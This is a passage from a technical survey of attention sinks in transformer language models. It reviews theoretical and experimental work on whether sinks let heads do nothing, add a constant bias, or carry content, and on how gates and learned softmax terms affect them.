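at every position $i$ except the trigger, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the inputs. The multi-layer theorem is weaker. In a stack of softmax layers, at least one layer must have such a sink for at least one position other than the BOS token and the trigger. The theorem doesn't determine which layer this is.

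Both results hold for every model that solves the task, however it was trained. The proof also works when the attention weights don't sum to one, as long as their sum stays above some positive constant and adding a token never raises the weight on existing tokens.

ReLU attention doesn't meet that condition, because it replaces each negative score with zero and doesn't normalise the results to sum to one. A head can therefore give every token a weight of zero. Ran-Milo constructs a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task perfectly and gives the BOS token no attention at positions other than the trigger. Trained models behaved as the theory predicts. On inputs of 16 tokens, one-layer softmax models put nearly all their attention on the BOS token except at the trigger, while ReLU models reached similar accuracy with almost no attention on it. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads,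 some heads had strong sinks and at least one had none, which the multi-layer theorem allows.

The theorems show what this task requires, but not that heads in real language models face such a task. Any output other than zero counts as an error in this task, while a real head may be able to add a little noise without doing harm. The theorems also cover only stacks of attention layers with one head per layer. In a full transformer, another head or the next feed-forward network might cancel an unwanted update.

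The task also requires a no-op by definition, because the target output away from the trigger is zero. If that target were a fixed vector $c$ instead, then by the same reasoning the BOS token's value would have to be $c$, and the other positions would still have to put their attention on BOS. Normalisation can therefore produce a sink that adds either a constant or nothing.

### Heads that are active on some inputs and dormant on others

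Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) had already found evidence, in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, that real heads face a similar task. They first trained a one-layer transformer on strings of characters. Most characters followed fixed probabilities that depended only on the character before. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character repeated the one before the trigger, so "at" was followed by another "a". The feed-forward network can learn the fixed probabilities by itself, but copying requires attention.

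At triggers, the trained head attended to the preceding character. Elsewhere it attended mostly to the BOS token and added very little. Deleting the attention layer ruined the copying but did not affect the other predictions. Guo and colleagues call a head active at tokens where it contributes substantially and dormant at tokens where it does not.

They also attribute this state to a feedback loop in training. When the BOS token's value is small, it is the least harmful place for unneeded attention, so training raises its score. As more positions attend to it, anything it adds does more damage, so training shrinks its value further. With ReLU attention, this loop never started, and the model learned both parts of the task within 200 steps.

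Their simplified mathematical model also has solutions without a strong sink, in which the BOS token's value cancels the average of the other values. This works because the model assumes that each character occurs equally often before every position, so the average never changes. In Ran-Milo's task the content is random, so no fixed vector can cancel it. Real text is closer to Ran-Milo's task in this respect because it also varies.

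In Llama 2 7B, Guo and colleagues found a head in layer 16 that is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that switches on and off from token to token. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the BOS token. In this head, the BOS token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

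To measure how common dormancy is, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for inactive heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They scored each head in 12 ways, for example by its attention to the first token or the length of its output vector. They then zeroed the outputs of the heads that looked inactive on each input. The table gives the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, within 1% of the original.

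| Model | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The comparison somewhat favours the other scores, because it uses the best of 11 for each model. But one of those scores, the length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer, was among the top three in 13 of the 14 models. Output length is evidently a better sign of inactivity than a sink.

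These results complicate the no-op argument. Some heads are inactive without a strong first-token sink, so a head can do nothing by other means. Many heads that do have a sink are still needed. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of heads give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average, but only 8.6% of heads could be removed when they were selected by this attention.

The second result is still compatible with no-ops. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed a head for the whole input, so their test would count a head as active even if, like the one in Gemma, it is dormant at most tokens and important at a few. Alternatively, some sink heads may add a constant that the model needs.

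### Why an unwanted update might do harm

Barbero and colleagues propose that the harm comes from over-mixing. Attention outputs are averages, and repeated averaging makes positions harder to tell apart. Suppose three positions hold the numbers 0, 6 and 12, and each repeatedly replaces its number with the average of the numbers at all positions it can attend to under a causal mask.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
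|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| After one layer | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| After two layers | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| After three layers | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

The difference between positions 2 and 3 halves in every layer. A real transformer adds the average to the existing vector instead of replacing it, which slows this convergence, and its feed-forward networks can separate positions again. Positions collapse completely onto a single vector mainly in simplified models without these features. Barbero and colleagues focus more on a milder form, in which the last positions of a long text become nearly identical.

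They derive a limit on how much a change at position $i$ can affect position $j$ after $L$ layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar A^{(\ell)}$$

A path takes one step per layer, either staying at a position or moving to a later one that attends to it. $\bar A^{(\ell)}$ is the total attention weight for that step, plus a term for staying in place, and $C$ is the most that any layer can amplify a change. Suppose each layer has one head, which sends 90% of its attention to the first token. If a path moves between ordinary positions in two layers, those moves contribute a factor of at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Changes to later tokens can't travel through the first token, because it doesn't attend to them.

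The formula gives only an upper limit and ignores that changing a token also changes the attention weights, so Barbero and colleagues tested the effect directly in Gemma 7B. They replaced one word in a sentence, such as "greatest" with "best", and found that the change spread much further through the model when they removed the BOS token. However, Gemma had learned to rely on that token, so the test doesn't measure how much a model trained without a sink would mix information between tokens.

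If sinks limit mixing, they should be stronger in models that face more of it. Barbero and colleagues looked at three conditions:

- **Context length.** They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at greater lengths, while all the models reached similar losses.
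- **Depth.** Sinks are more common in the larger Llama 3.1 models, which also have more layers: 32, 80 and 126 in the three sizes.
- **Data packing.** Developers usually join documents together and cut the result into pieces of equal length. With no token fixed at the start of each piece, 65% of heads had a first-token sink. With a BOS token fixed there, 91% did. A sink also formed when tokens could attend only within their own document.

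The results are consistent with over-mixing but don't rule out other explanations. A longer text contains more tokens that a given head should ignore, so the plain no-op argument also predicts more sinks. The larger Llama models have more heads and wider vectors as well as more layers. The packing results mainly confirm that a token with a fixed position makes a good sink. Removing the fixed BOS token after training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, but that model had never been trained on text without one.

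A sink can prevent over-mixing even if its value isn't zero. If it adds the same vector at every position, it still keeps attention away from ordinary tokens and leaves the differences between positions unchanged. The evidence for a no-op in Gemma's apostrophe head is the small norm of its BOS value vector, not the reduced mixing.

Another experiment tests whether unwanted updates matter. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models of about 1 million parameters to answer a question at the end of a text. The first token received 31.6% of the attention on average when the loss also covered the prediction of every token along the way, but 4.9% when it covered just the answer. In the second case, most positions don't have to produce a good prediction, so a stray update there does little harm and a sink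 should be less useful.

The three runs without the extra predictions also gave consistent results, at 5.1%, 4.6% and 5.0%, while the runs with them varied widely. But removing the predictions also removes most of the training signal, and Gu and colleagues found that weaker optimisation produces weaker sinks. Neither version learned the task well, as both answered about a third of the questions correctly and returning any candidate answer from the text would have scored 25%.

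### Gates that can close a head

If heads use sinks because they cannot turn themselves off, a built-in off switch should make the sinks disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this with the kind of gate that Fesser and colleagues later used in vision transformers:

$$\tilde o_i = o_i \odot \sigma(x_i W_g)$$

Here $x_i$ is the normalised vector at the receiving position, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which gives numbers between zero and one.

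They trained several versions of a 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. The model uses about 2.5 billion of its parameters for each token.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| Separate for each channel of each head | 0.12 | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| One number per head | 0.17 | 7.3% | 5.79 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.27 | 30.1% | 5.80 |
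| On the value vectors | 0.22 | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Unable to fall below 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The gate in the last row has the same form as the one in the second row and also improves the model's predictions, but it can reduce a head's output by at most half, and the sink barely changed. A gate that closes by the same amount for every input also left most of the sink in place. The no-op argument predicts this, because a head that is useful only sometimes needs a switch that responds to the input.

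The gate on the value vectors depends only on the token that sends information, so it can block that token's information for every recipient but can't turn a head off at one position and leave it on at another. A gate shared by all heads fails for a similar reason, because one head may need to be on at a position where another should be off.

Qiu and colleagues removed most of the sink with a gate that used a single number per head, which was nearly as effective as a separate number for each channel. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (November 2026), Kim, Shin and Park found that a gate acting on each channel separately weakened the sink's shared pattern more than other patterns. Most of this selectivity disappeared when they replaced the gate's values with their average across channels. Since one number per head was enough to remove most of the sink, the gate probably doesn't need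 to filter selectively and only needs to be able to turn the head off.

Kim and colleagues also trained Pythia-410M with and without gating. Gating reduced the first token's average share of attention from 8.4% to 1.3%, and the gradient reaching that token's value vector fell from about 25 times the average for other tokens to about 6 times. The gate contributes directly to this drop in gradient, because a closed gate also blocks the gradient from that position. Gating therefore gives heads a way to do nothing and also removes some of the pressure that may produce massive activations.

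Rizwan and colleagues, by contrast, could not reproduce the effect of gating on sinks. In their small models, gating lowered the average attention to the first token only from 31.6% to 26.1%, a change far smaller than the differences between runs of the same design. But the gates had barely learned to close. Their average value was 0.69 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.12 in the much longer training by Qiu and colleagues. Because the gates stayed mostly open, the result is inconclusive about what happens when heads can turn off.

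### A learned number in the softmax

The learned number in each head of OpenAI's gpt-oss models is a simpler switch. For head $h$, this number $b_h$ enters the softmax as the score of an imaginary extra token:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model discards the share that goes to $b_h$ and doesn't rescale the remaining weights. If three tokens have scores of 4, 1 and 0, and $b_h$ is 0, the tokens together receive 98% of the attention. If the head lowers all three scores by ten, they receive only 0.3%. The same change would have no effect with an ordinary softmax. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that including $b_h$ allows a head to "pay no attention to any tokens".

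Yet first-token sinks persist in these models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the sinks' strength rises and falls from layer to layer in gpt-oss-20b. Half of its layers can attend to only the most recent 128 tokens, so tokens further into the text can't attend to the first one there. As Yang and Song point out, zero attention to the first token in such a layer results from the architecture and doesn't show that the model no longer needs a sink. The layers that can attend to the whole text do have sinks.

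*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of the same switch in another language model. In some heads, the learned number absorbed much of the attention that would otherwise have gone to a sink, but in others it received little and the first token remained the main sink.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the learned number can't replace everything a sink does, because it has no value vector and so lets a head add nothing but doesn't let it add a constant. They did not test this, and another possible explanation is that $b_h$, the learned number in gpt-oss, is the same for every query. A head can therefore turn off only by lowering its scores for all visible tokens, and it may be easier to learn to raise the score of one token that is always there. The extra key that took over the sink in Gu and colleagues' small models also added nothing, but it was a vector, so a query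 could match it more or less closely.

### Whether the function has moved elsewhere

A model may still do what a sink did after the sink disappears. A model trained with a gate from the start, for example, could do the same work somewhere else. Ran-Milo expects this of methods that discourage attention to the BOS token but keep the ordinary softmax, because the model may create an equivalent sink at another position, head or layer. The GPT-2 study by Ran-Milo and colleagues is another reason for concern, since other models form sinks without the parts that GPT-2 uses.

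Qiu and colleagues measured only the attention to the first token, so they could have missed a new sink elsewhere, such as at a full stop. The gating experiment in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* makes this unlikely, because gating sharply reduced sinks anywhere in the first half of the text.

In Qiu and colleagues' model, the gate performs the no-op instead. Its average value is 0.12, so it suppresses most of the heads' output. The heads still often do nothing, but they no longer need a sink token to do so.

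A constant update could also have moved from the sink to the feed-forward networks. A gate can't supply a missing constant, because it can only shrink what a head produces, but the feed-forward networks can add the same vector at every position. That doesn't explain why the gates had different effects on the sink, though. Every version of the model had feed-forward networks, including the one whose gate couldn't fall below 0.5, and that version kept its sink. If the sink's main function had been to add a constant, it should have made little difference whether the gate could close.

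The comparison is therefore good evidence that most of the attention to the first token in that model served to turn heads off. It is weaker evidence about any particular head, because the figures are averages over the whole network. A minority of heads could have used the sink to add a constant, and the feed-forward networks could then have taken over adding it, without changing the averages much. In vision transformers, gating removed no-op-like sinks but increased the number of sinks with longer value vectors, and averaging over both kinds would have hidden the difference.

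## Sinks as a constant added to every position

When a head uses its sink to add a fixed vector, every position that attends to the sink shifts in the same direction, just as a bias term shifts a linear layer's output. The head therefore has an effect even though it passes on no content, and later layers can learn to rely on the shift. Sun and colleagues proposed this role for sinks in 2024.

### Splitting a head's output

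If $C$ is the set of sink positions, the output of a head at position $i$ has two parts:

$$o_i = \sum_{j\in C} A_{ij}\,v_j \;+\; \sum_{j\notin C} A_{ij}\,v_j$$

Sun and colleagues plotted both parts of the output for LLaMA2-7B on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where the sinks are the word "Summer" and the first full stop. The sinks' part was almost the same at every position, and it looked much the same for other texts. They concluded that the model had learned a bias term that its designers had not provided.

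Consistency across tokens is not, on its own, strong evidence that the sinks' contribution is independent of the input, although Su and colleagues treat it as such. When a sink broadcasts content, all recipients within one input also receive the same vector, as they did in the toy broadcast task of Fesser and colleagues. Only a comparison between inputs can distinguish a broadcast from a constant, and the plots are weaker evidence for that distinction than an intervention would be.

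### Replacing a sink with its average

Sun and colleagues ran a firmer test on two models, setting the massive activations to zero or to their averages. They also measured accuracy, which is averaged here over five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

| Model and measure | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, perplexity | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
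| LLaMA2-13B, perplexity | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |
| LLaMA2-13B, accuracy | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The averages came from a different collection of texts than the test passages, both in this test and when Owen and colleagues repeated it on more models.

The test shows that the massive activations are constant, but the column of zeros doesn't show that other positions need the vector a sink sends them. Without its massive activations, a sink loses both its usual value vector and the key that attracts attention. Attention then moves to ordinary tokens, and heads that should have added nothing add unwanted mixtures instead. A model that used its sinks only for no-ops could therefore collapse in the same way.

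The test also fixes only a few channels and leaves thousands of smaller ones free to vary. In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fixed every channel of the sinks' keys and values while looking for a way to store activations in fewer bits. They averaged each model's sink keys and values over 64 short passages, then used these averages as fixed templates in place of the computed vectors at every layer where massive activations persist. The table gives their results at full precision, with accuracy averaged over eight common-sense tests.

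| Model | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, templates | Perplexity, unchanged | Perplexity, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 60.99% | 60.91% | 7.81 | 7.82 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 62.44% | 62.44% | 5.47 | 5.48 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 68.95% | 68.84% | 3.32 | 3.33 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 66.89% | 65.84% | 5.32 | 5.35 |

This is close to a donor swap, but with an average in place of another input's vector. The test is most informative about punctuation. The templates remove any summary of the preceding sentence from what a full stop sends in the middle layers, and the models lose almost no accuracy. Mistral lost about one point, so its sinks may carry a little content. Having massive activations at punctuation and at words such as "and" doesn't by itself explain Mistral's loss, because LLaMA-2-70B has them there too and lost only a tenth of a point.

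Chen, Lee and colleagues interpret the constant as part of a no-op. In LLaMA-2-7B, they found that the value matrix maps the sink's vector almost to zero. The template test would be passed by both a near-zero constant and a sizeable one, so distinguishing them requires measuring what the receiving positions get.

### What a fixed vector can tell a recipient

If the value vector $v_s$ of a sink is exactly the same for every input, the mutual information between the vector and the input is zero. Even a recipient that could read the vector perfectly would get no information about the input from it.

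The attention weight on the sink can still vary. For a head with one sink, the output is

$$o_i = A_{is}\,v_s + (1-A_{is})\,\tilde o_i, \qquad A_{is} = \sigma\Big(s_{is} - \log\sum_{j\neq s} e^{s_{ij}}\Big)$$

where $\tilde o_i$ is what the head would produce if the sink were not there, $s_{is}$ is the sink's score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The logarithm measures how well the other visible tokens match the query at $i$. When one of them matches well, the sink's weight falls and the rest of the output comes through at greater strength. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, derive the factor $1-A_{is}$ and describe it as a gate that the model has built out of its sink. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves the same for a learned number in the softmax, like the one in gpt-oss, which takes the place of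 $s_{is}$.

In the following example, two recipients, P and Q, use the same head and see the same three tokens. The sink has the value (3, 0), token B has (0, 2) and token C has (1, 1).

| | Recipient P | Recipient Q |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the sink, B and C | 3, 1, 0 | 1, 3, 0 |
| Attention weights | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.114, 0.844, 0.042 |
| Sink's part of the output | (2.53, 0) | (0.34, 0) |
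| Rest of the output | (0.04, 0.27) | (0.04, 1.73) |

The sink pushes both recipients in the same direction, but its push on P is more than seven times as large. Now suppose a different token replaces B, and Q's score for it is 0 instead of 3. The sink's weight at Q rises to 0.576, and its contribution to the output rises to (1.73, 0). Later layers at Q could use this increase as a sign that the head found no match in the text, which is information about the input.

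That information arises at Q, however, where the head compares Q's query with the keys of the visible tokens. The sink's vector is the same whether or not B is in the text, so the sink hasn't gathered or carried the information. Each recipient also gets only one number per head, and that number differs between recipients. If a head has several sinks with fixed values, the mixture of values a recipient gets can tag it, as in the two-sink head that *Attention Sinks* describes, but the recipient's own query still determines that mixture. A sink with a fixed value therefore supplies a constant update, even where the strength of that update varies. To broadcast content, a sink needs a value vector that changes with the input.

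An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, tested whether models need the constant vector that sinks add or the ability to vary its strength. In LLaMA2-7B, the attention on sinks ranged from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens, which suggests that a plain bias term would not fully account for what sinks do. The researchers trained five versions of GPT-2, each with a different addition to its attention, and checked whether massive activations formed.

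| Addition to each head | Supplies a constant | Constant varies in strength | Can turn down the rest | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | – | No | Yes |
| Learned vector added to the output | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Learned vector with its own weight, ordinary attention left intact | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learned key and value inside the softmax | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Learned factor that multiplies the output | No | – | Yes | No |

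Giving the model a constant did not stop massive activations from forming, whether or not the constant's strength could vary. They disappeared only in the two versions that could reduce the rest of the head's output. Sun and colleagues had earlier trained a GPT-2 model with a learned key and value in each head. That model did not develop massive activations, which they took as a sign that models need a bias. The comparison by An and colleagues suggests that the softmax weight on the extra key mattered more than the vector attached to it.

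This supports the no-op account, but GPT-2 is small, and the table's outcome is massive activations rather than sinks, and the two can occur separately. A model might also use a constant that its sink supplies even if the need for a constant did not produce the sink.

### Removing and enriching sinks in omnimodal models

In *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) study models that process video, audio and text together, mainly Qwen2.5-Omni. They argue that sinks do more than absorb attention, and describe the sink's value vector as a "global signal" that organises the whole representation.

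They first removed attention heads one at a time and measured accuracy on AVHBench, which tests whether a model hallucinates sights from a video's audio or sounds from its images.

| Head removed | Average attention to the sink | Change, imagined sights | Change, imagined sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 0.76 | +0.88% | +0.48% |
| Layer 11, head 6 | 0.70 | +0.62% | +0.09% |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 0.78 | −3.43% | −0.48% |
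| Layer 16, head 14 | 0.88 | −2.55% | −0.13% |

Heads with similar sink scores had opposite effects, so a high score doesn't make a head redundant. Yoo and colleagues infer that sink values encode something functional. But these heads, like the ones Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed, may still attend to other tokens at some positions. A head that gives the sink 88% of its attention on average could give it none at one position in eight, and removing that head would then hurt even if the sink's value were zero.

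Next, they set the largest entry of the sink's key to zero, which removed most of the attention to the sink. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 65.79% to 61.31% on AVUT, a test of video understanding that depends on sound, and from 54.14% to 48.62% on DailyOmni, which covers everyday videos. The accuracy of a second model, video-SALMONN2+, fell from 51.71% to 37.76% on DailyOmni. They conclude that the sink's key carries meaningful information.

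However, the key determines where attention goes, not what information is read there. Disabling the key pushes attention onto ordinary tokens, which also caused errors in the toy no-op task of Fesser and colleagues. The no-op account therefore also predicts lower accuracy.

A third experiment tests communication more directly. Yoo and colleagues removed the causal mask for the sinks alone, from the layer where they form to the second-to-last layer, so that the sinks could attend to the whole video and question. If the sinks were hubs that only lacked access to later tokens, this should have changed their representations. But the head outputs at the sinks stayed nearly identical, and accuracy rose by only 0.09 to 0.25 points in four comparisons. Changing the starting layer had an effect of about the same size. On AVHBench, removing the mask starting at layer 3 lowered accuracy from 70.91%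 to 70.67%, while starting at layer 5 raised it to 71.08%.

The experiment shows that sinks in these models take up very little of the content that becomes available when they can attend to later tokens. Massive activations are a likely reason, because they leave the rest of the vector small after normalisation. The models hadn't been trained to use such sinks, so the experiment doesn't show what training could produce.

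A fourth intervention provides the study's best evidence that the constant itself is useful. For each head, Yoo and colleagues enlarged the component of the output along the sink's value vector while keeping the output's length the same. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points, averaged over five runs. Turning the outputs towards the value of a random text token instead lowered accuracy by 2.6 to 10.5 points. The direction clearly matters, but the gains are about as large as the variation between runs, and in the 7-billion-parameter model accuracy fell slightly on two of the four benchmarks. One possible explanation for the gains is that the rest of the network is already adapted to this direction. Since the length is fixed, turning an output towards a constant also reduces the content in it, which resembles partly closing the head.

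Yoo and colleagues describe the sink's vector as both a "global signal" and a "shared bias". The vector is global because it reaches nearly every position, but a signal has to be able to differ from one occasion to the next, so "shared bias" fits their results better. None of their four interventions swaps the sink's value between two videos to see whether the answers shift towards the other video. Without such a result, a drop in accuracy is not evidence of communication, because disturbing a constant that the model relies on could also lower accuracy, even if the constant carries no information about the video.

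### Sink values that oppose the content

The accounts above treat the sink's vector either as nearly zero or as a bias of no particular direction. In *Contribution Weights*, published in June 2026, Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that it has a systematic direction, roughly against the content. They measure how much each token adds to an output along the direction in which that output points:

$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

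Here $v_j$ is the value vector after the output matrix has mapped it to the residual stream. The contributions to one output sum to one, and a token that opposes the output has a negative contribution. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average but made only 14.2% of the contribution to a layer's output. Attention explained 8% of the variance in the first token's contribution, compared with 45% for other tokens.

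The value vectors of ordinary tokens tend to point in a common direction, with an average cosine of about 0.2 between them. The value vector of the first token, which is the sink, has a cosine of about −0.2 with theirs. Its cosine with the average of many ordinary values is more negative, at about $-0.2/\sqrt{0.2}$, or −0.45, if those values are equally long and have cosines of 0.2 with each other.

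Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that the sink counteracts a drift. A head that attends mostly to the sink still gives small weights to many other tokens, and because their values share a direction, these contributions add up instead of cancelling. Suppose the average of the ordinary values has length 1, the sink's value has length 0.3 and a cosine of −0.45 with that average, and the sink receives 90% of the attention. Along the direction of that average, the other tokens then contribute 0.1 and the sink contributes about −0.12, so the two nearly cancel.

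| | Along the content direction | At right angles to it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Sink | −0.12 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Head's output | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Output if the sink's value were zero | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The sink cancels the drift, but it also leaves a fixed vector at right angles to the content. Setting the sink's value to zero would make the output shorter, and so closer to a literal no-op, but all of the remaining output would be stray content. Cunningham and Muça Cirone saw this pattern in Llama. The shortest head outputs lay outside a cone around the content direction when the sink's value was intact, and inside it when the value was set to zero.

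They also found that a head's output is shortest when the sink receives somewhat less than all of the attention, and they attribute this to the opposing directions. This is weaker evidence of opposition than it seems, because the same thing happens when the sink's value is at right angles to the average ordinary value. In their approximation, the output is shortest at less than 100% attention to the sink whenever the dot product of those two values is smaller than the squared length of the sink's value. With the lengths in the example, the output is shortest at 92% if the two values are at right angles and at 83% if they oppose each other.

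To test whether the sink's value matters to the model, they multiplied it by a factor between one and zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-8B and measured perplexity on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the factor fell, which would not happen if the value were an inert placeholder. This is better evidence against a pure no-op than zeroing massive activations or the sink's key, because it changes what the sink adds to other positions while leaving its key alone.

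However, Fu, Zeng and colleagues report that setting the first token's value to zero negligibly reduces performance. Both results can hold if perplexity rises steadily but only slightly. The size of the effect probably also differs between models, as it does for massive activations.

The scaling test removes both the cancellation and the vector at right angles, so it can't show which removal affects the model's output. Removing only the component along the content direction would separate their effects. Until someone does this, "suppressor" describes the geometry of sink values better than it describes their proven function. If the cancellation matters, the no-op account needs only a small correction, because the sink would still stop a head from adding unneeded content, but with a small opposing value instead of zero. If the vector at right angles matters, some heads use the sink to supply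 a bias.

Neither possibility requires the sink to carry information about the text. Shrinking the sink's value harms Llama-8B, while fixed templates do almost no harm in the Llama models that Chen, Lee and colleagues tested. These results suggest that the model depends on the vector but hardly on how it varies between inputs. Something similar may hold in vision transformers, where Fesser and colleagues found that replacing a broadcast-like sink's value with another sink's does much less harm than replacing it with an ordinary token's.

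## Whether a sink in a causal language model can gather information

In a causal language model, a sink at the first position can't depend on the rest of the text at all. This follows from the mask alone, whatever the model learned in training:

1. The vector that enters the first layer at this position depends only on the token there.
2. The mask leaves the position only itself to attend to. Softmax turns a single score into a weight of one, so each head outputs the position's own value vector.
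3. The feed-forward network treats each position separately, so it brings in nothing from elsewhere.
4. The vector that leaves the layer therefore still depends only on the first token, and the same reasoning applies to every layer above.

If $x_1^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at the first position after $\ell$ layers, then

$$x_1^{(\ell+1)} = F_\ell\big(x_1^{(\ell)}\big)$$

where $F_\ell$ depends only on the trained weights. Training can shape $F_\ell$ so that the position encodes something about text in general, but not about the text the model is reading.

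A standard BOS token therefore has the same vector in every prompt. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, checked this on eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The standard deviation across prompts was exactly zero in every layer they measured, while the vector at the next position varied. A developer could compute the BOS token's keys and values once and store them as constants. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, with 4,096 channels each for keys and values, so this would mean storing 262,144 numbers. If a chat template always puts the same few tokens after BOS, the vectors at their positions are constant too.

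*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) treats attention as message passing on a graph, where the attention weights set the strength of each link. If links point in the direction information travels and each position's link to itself is left out, position $k$ in a text of $T$ tokens has $k-1$ incoming links and $T-k$ outgoing ones. It can therefore relay information between $(k-1)(T-k)$ pairs of other positions. In a text of 101 tokens, this is 2,500 pairs for position 51 and zero for position 1. Position 1 has 100 outgoing links but no incoming ones, so it can send information but not gather it. Positions between the first and last can relay information, but only from earlier positions to later ones.

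### Probing sinks for content

Ruscio and colleagues also tested whether the most attended positions hold content. They took 64 Wikipedia passages, 16 on each of four topics, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the topic from the vector at a single position. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table gives the average attention a position received in the head that attended to it most.

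| Position | Attention | Topic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most attended, Qwen-2.5-3B, layer 5 | 0.991 | 0.219 |
| Most attended, Qwen-2.5-3B, layer 20 | 0.963 | 0.219 |
| Most attended, Qwen-2.5-3B, layer 25 | 0.946 | 0.219 |
| Most decodable, Mistral-7B, layer 22 | 0.0038 | 0.415 |
| Most decodable, Mistral-7B, layer 25 | 0.0034 | 0.402 |
| Most decodable, Mistral-7B, layer 30 | 0.0063 | 0.395 |

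They conclude that sinks are not content aggregators. This is right for the first position, but it already follows from the causal mask, which lets that position attend only to itself. The probes are too noisy to add much evidence. With 64 passages, a guessing classifier has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the best of 256 positions could reach about 40% by luck. The BOS token's vector is identical in every prompt and so contains no information about the topic, yet the classifier scored 0.31 on it in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 in Mistral. The table also compares the sinks of one model with the content positions of another.

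The first position can still pass on the identity of its own token, which matters in Qwen models because they have no BOS token. Ruscio and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-3B 300 prompts that differed only in their first token, and examined what attention heads wrote 64 tokens later. In two heads of layer 5 that gave the first position nearly all their attention, the identity of the first token accounted for 91% and 86% of the variance along the main direction in which the output varied. In a third head, it accounted for 17%.

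These percentages measure what the variation depends on, not how large it is. Nothing else in the prompts changed, so even a tiny difference that depended on the first token could produce a high percentage. Shi and colleagues found that the first position's vector in a related model, Qwen3-4B, was nearly identical across inputs, which suggests the variation may be small. Even if it is large, it only gives later positions information about one token, which they could have got by attending to that token anyway. That could count as broadcasting content in a narrow sense, but not as acting as a hub, because the first position has collected no information from other positions.

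In models with a BOS token, the signal from the sink is nearly constant. Ruscio and colleagues compared the 10% of heads that attended most to the first position with the 10% that attended least. Across prompts, the first group's outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.66 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.49 in Mistral, compared with 0.14 and 0.06 for the second group. The first group's similarities are well below 1 because its heads also attend to other tokens.

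A constant from the sink can still give the receiving token information about its position in the text. Suppose the sink's exponential in the softmax is 100 and that of every other token is 1. With 10 other tokens to attend to, the sink gets 91% of the attention, and with 200 it gets 33%. The constant's contribution therefore shrinks as the text goes on, and later layers could use its size as a rough measure of position. *What Are You Sinking?* (Ruscio, 2025) similarly describes sinks as reference points for a stable coordinate system. This role doesn't make a sink a hub, because a reference point is useful for staying the same and a hub has to change with the input.

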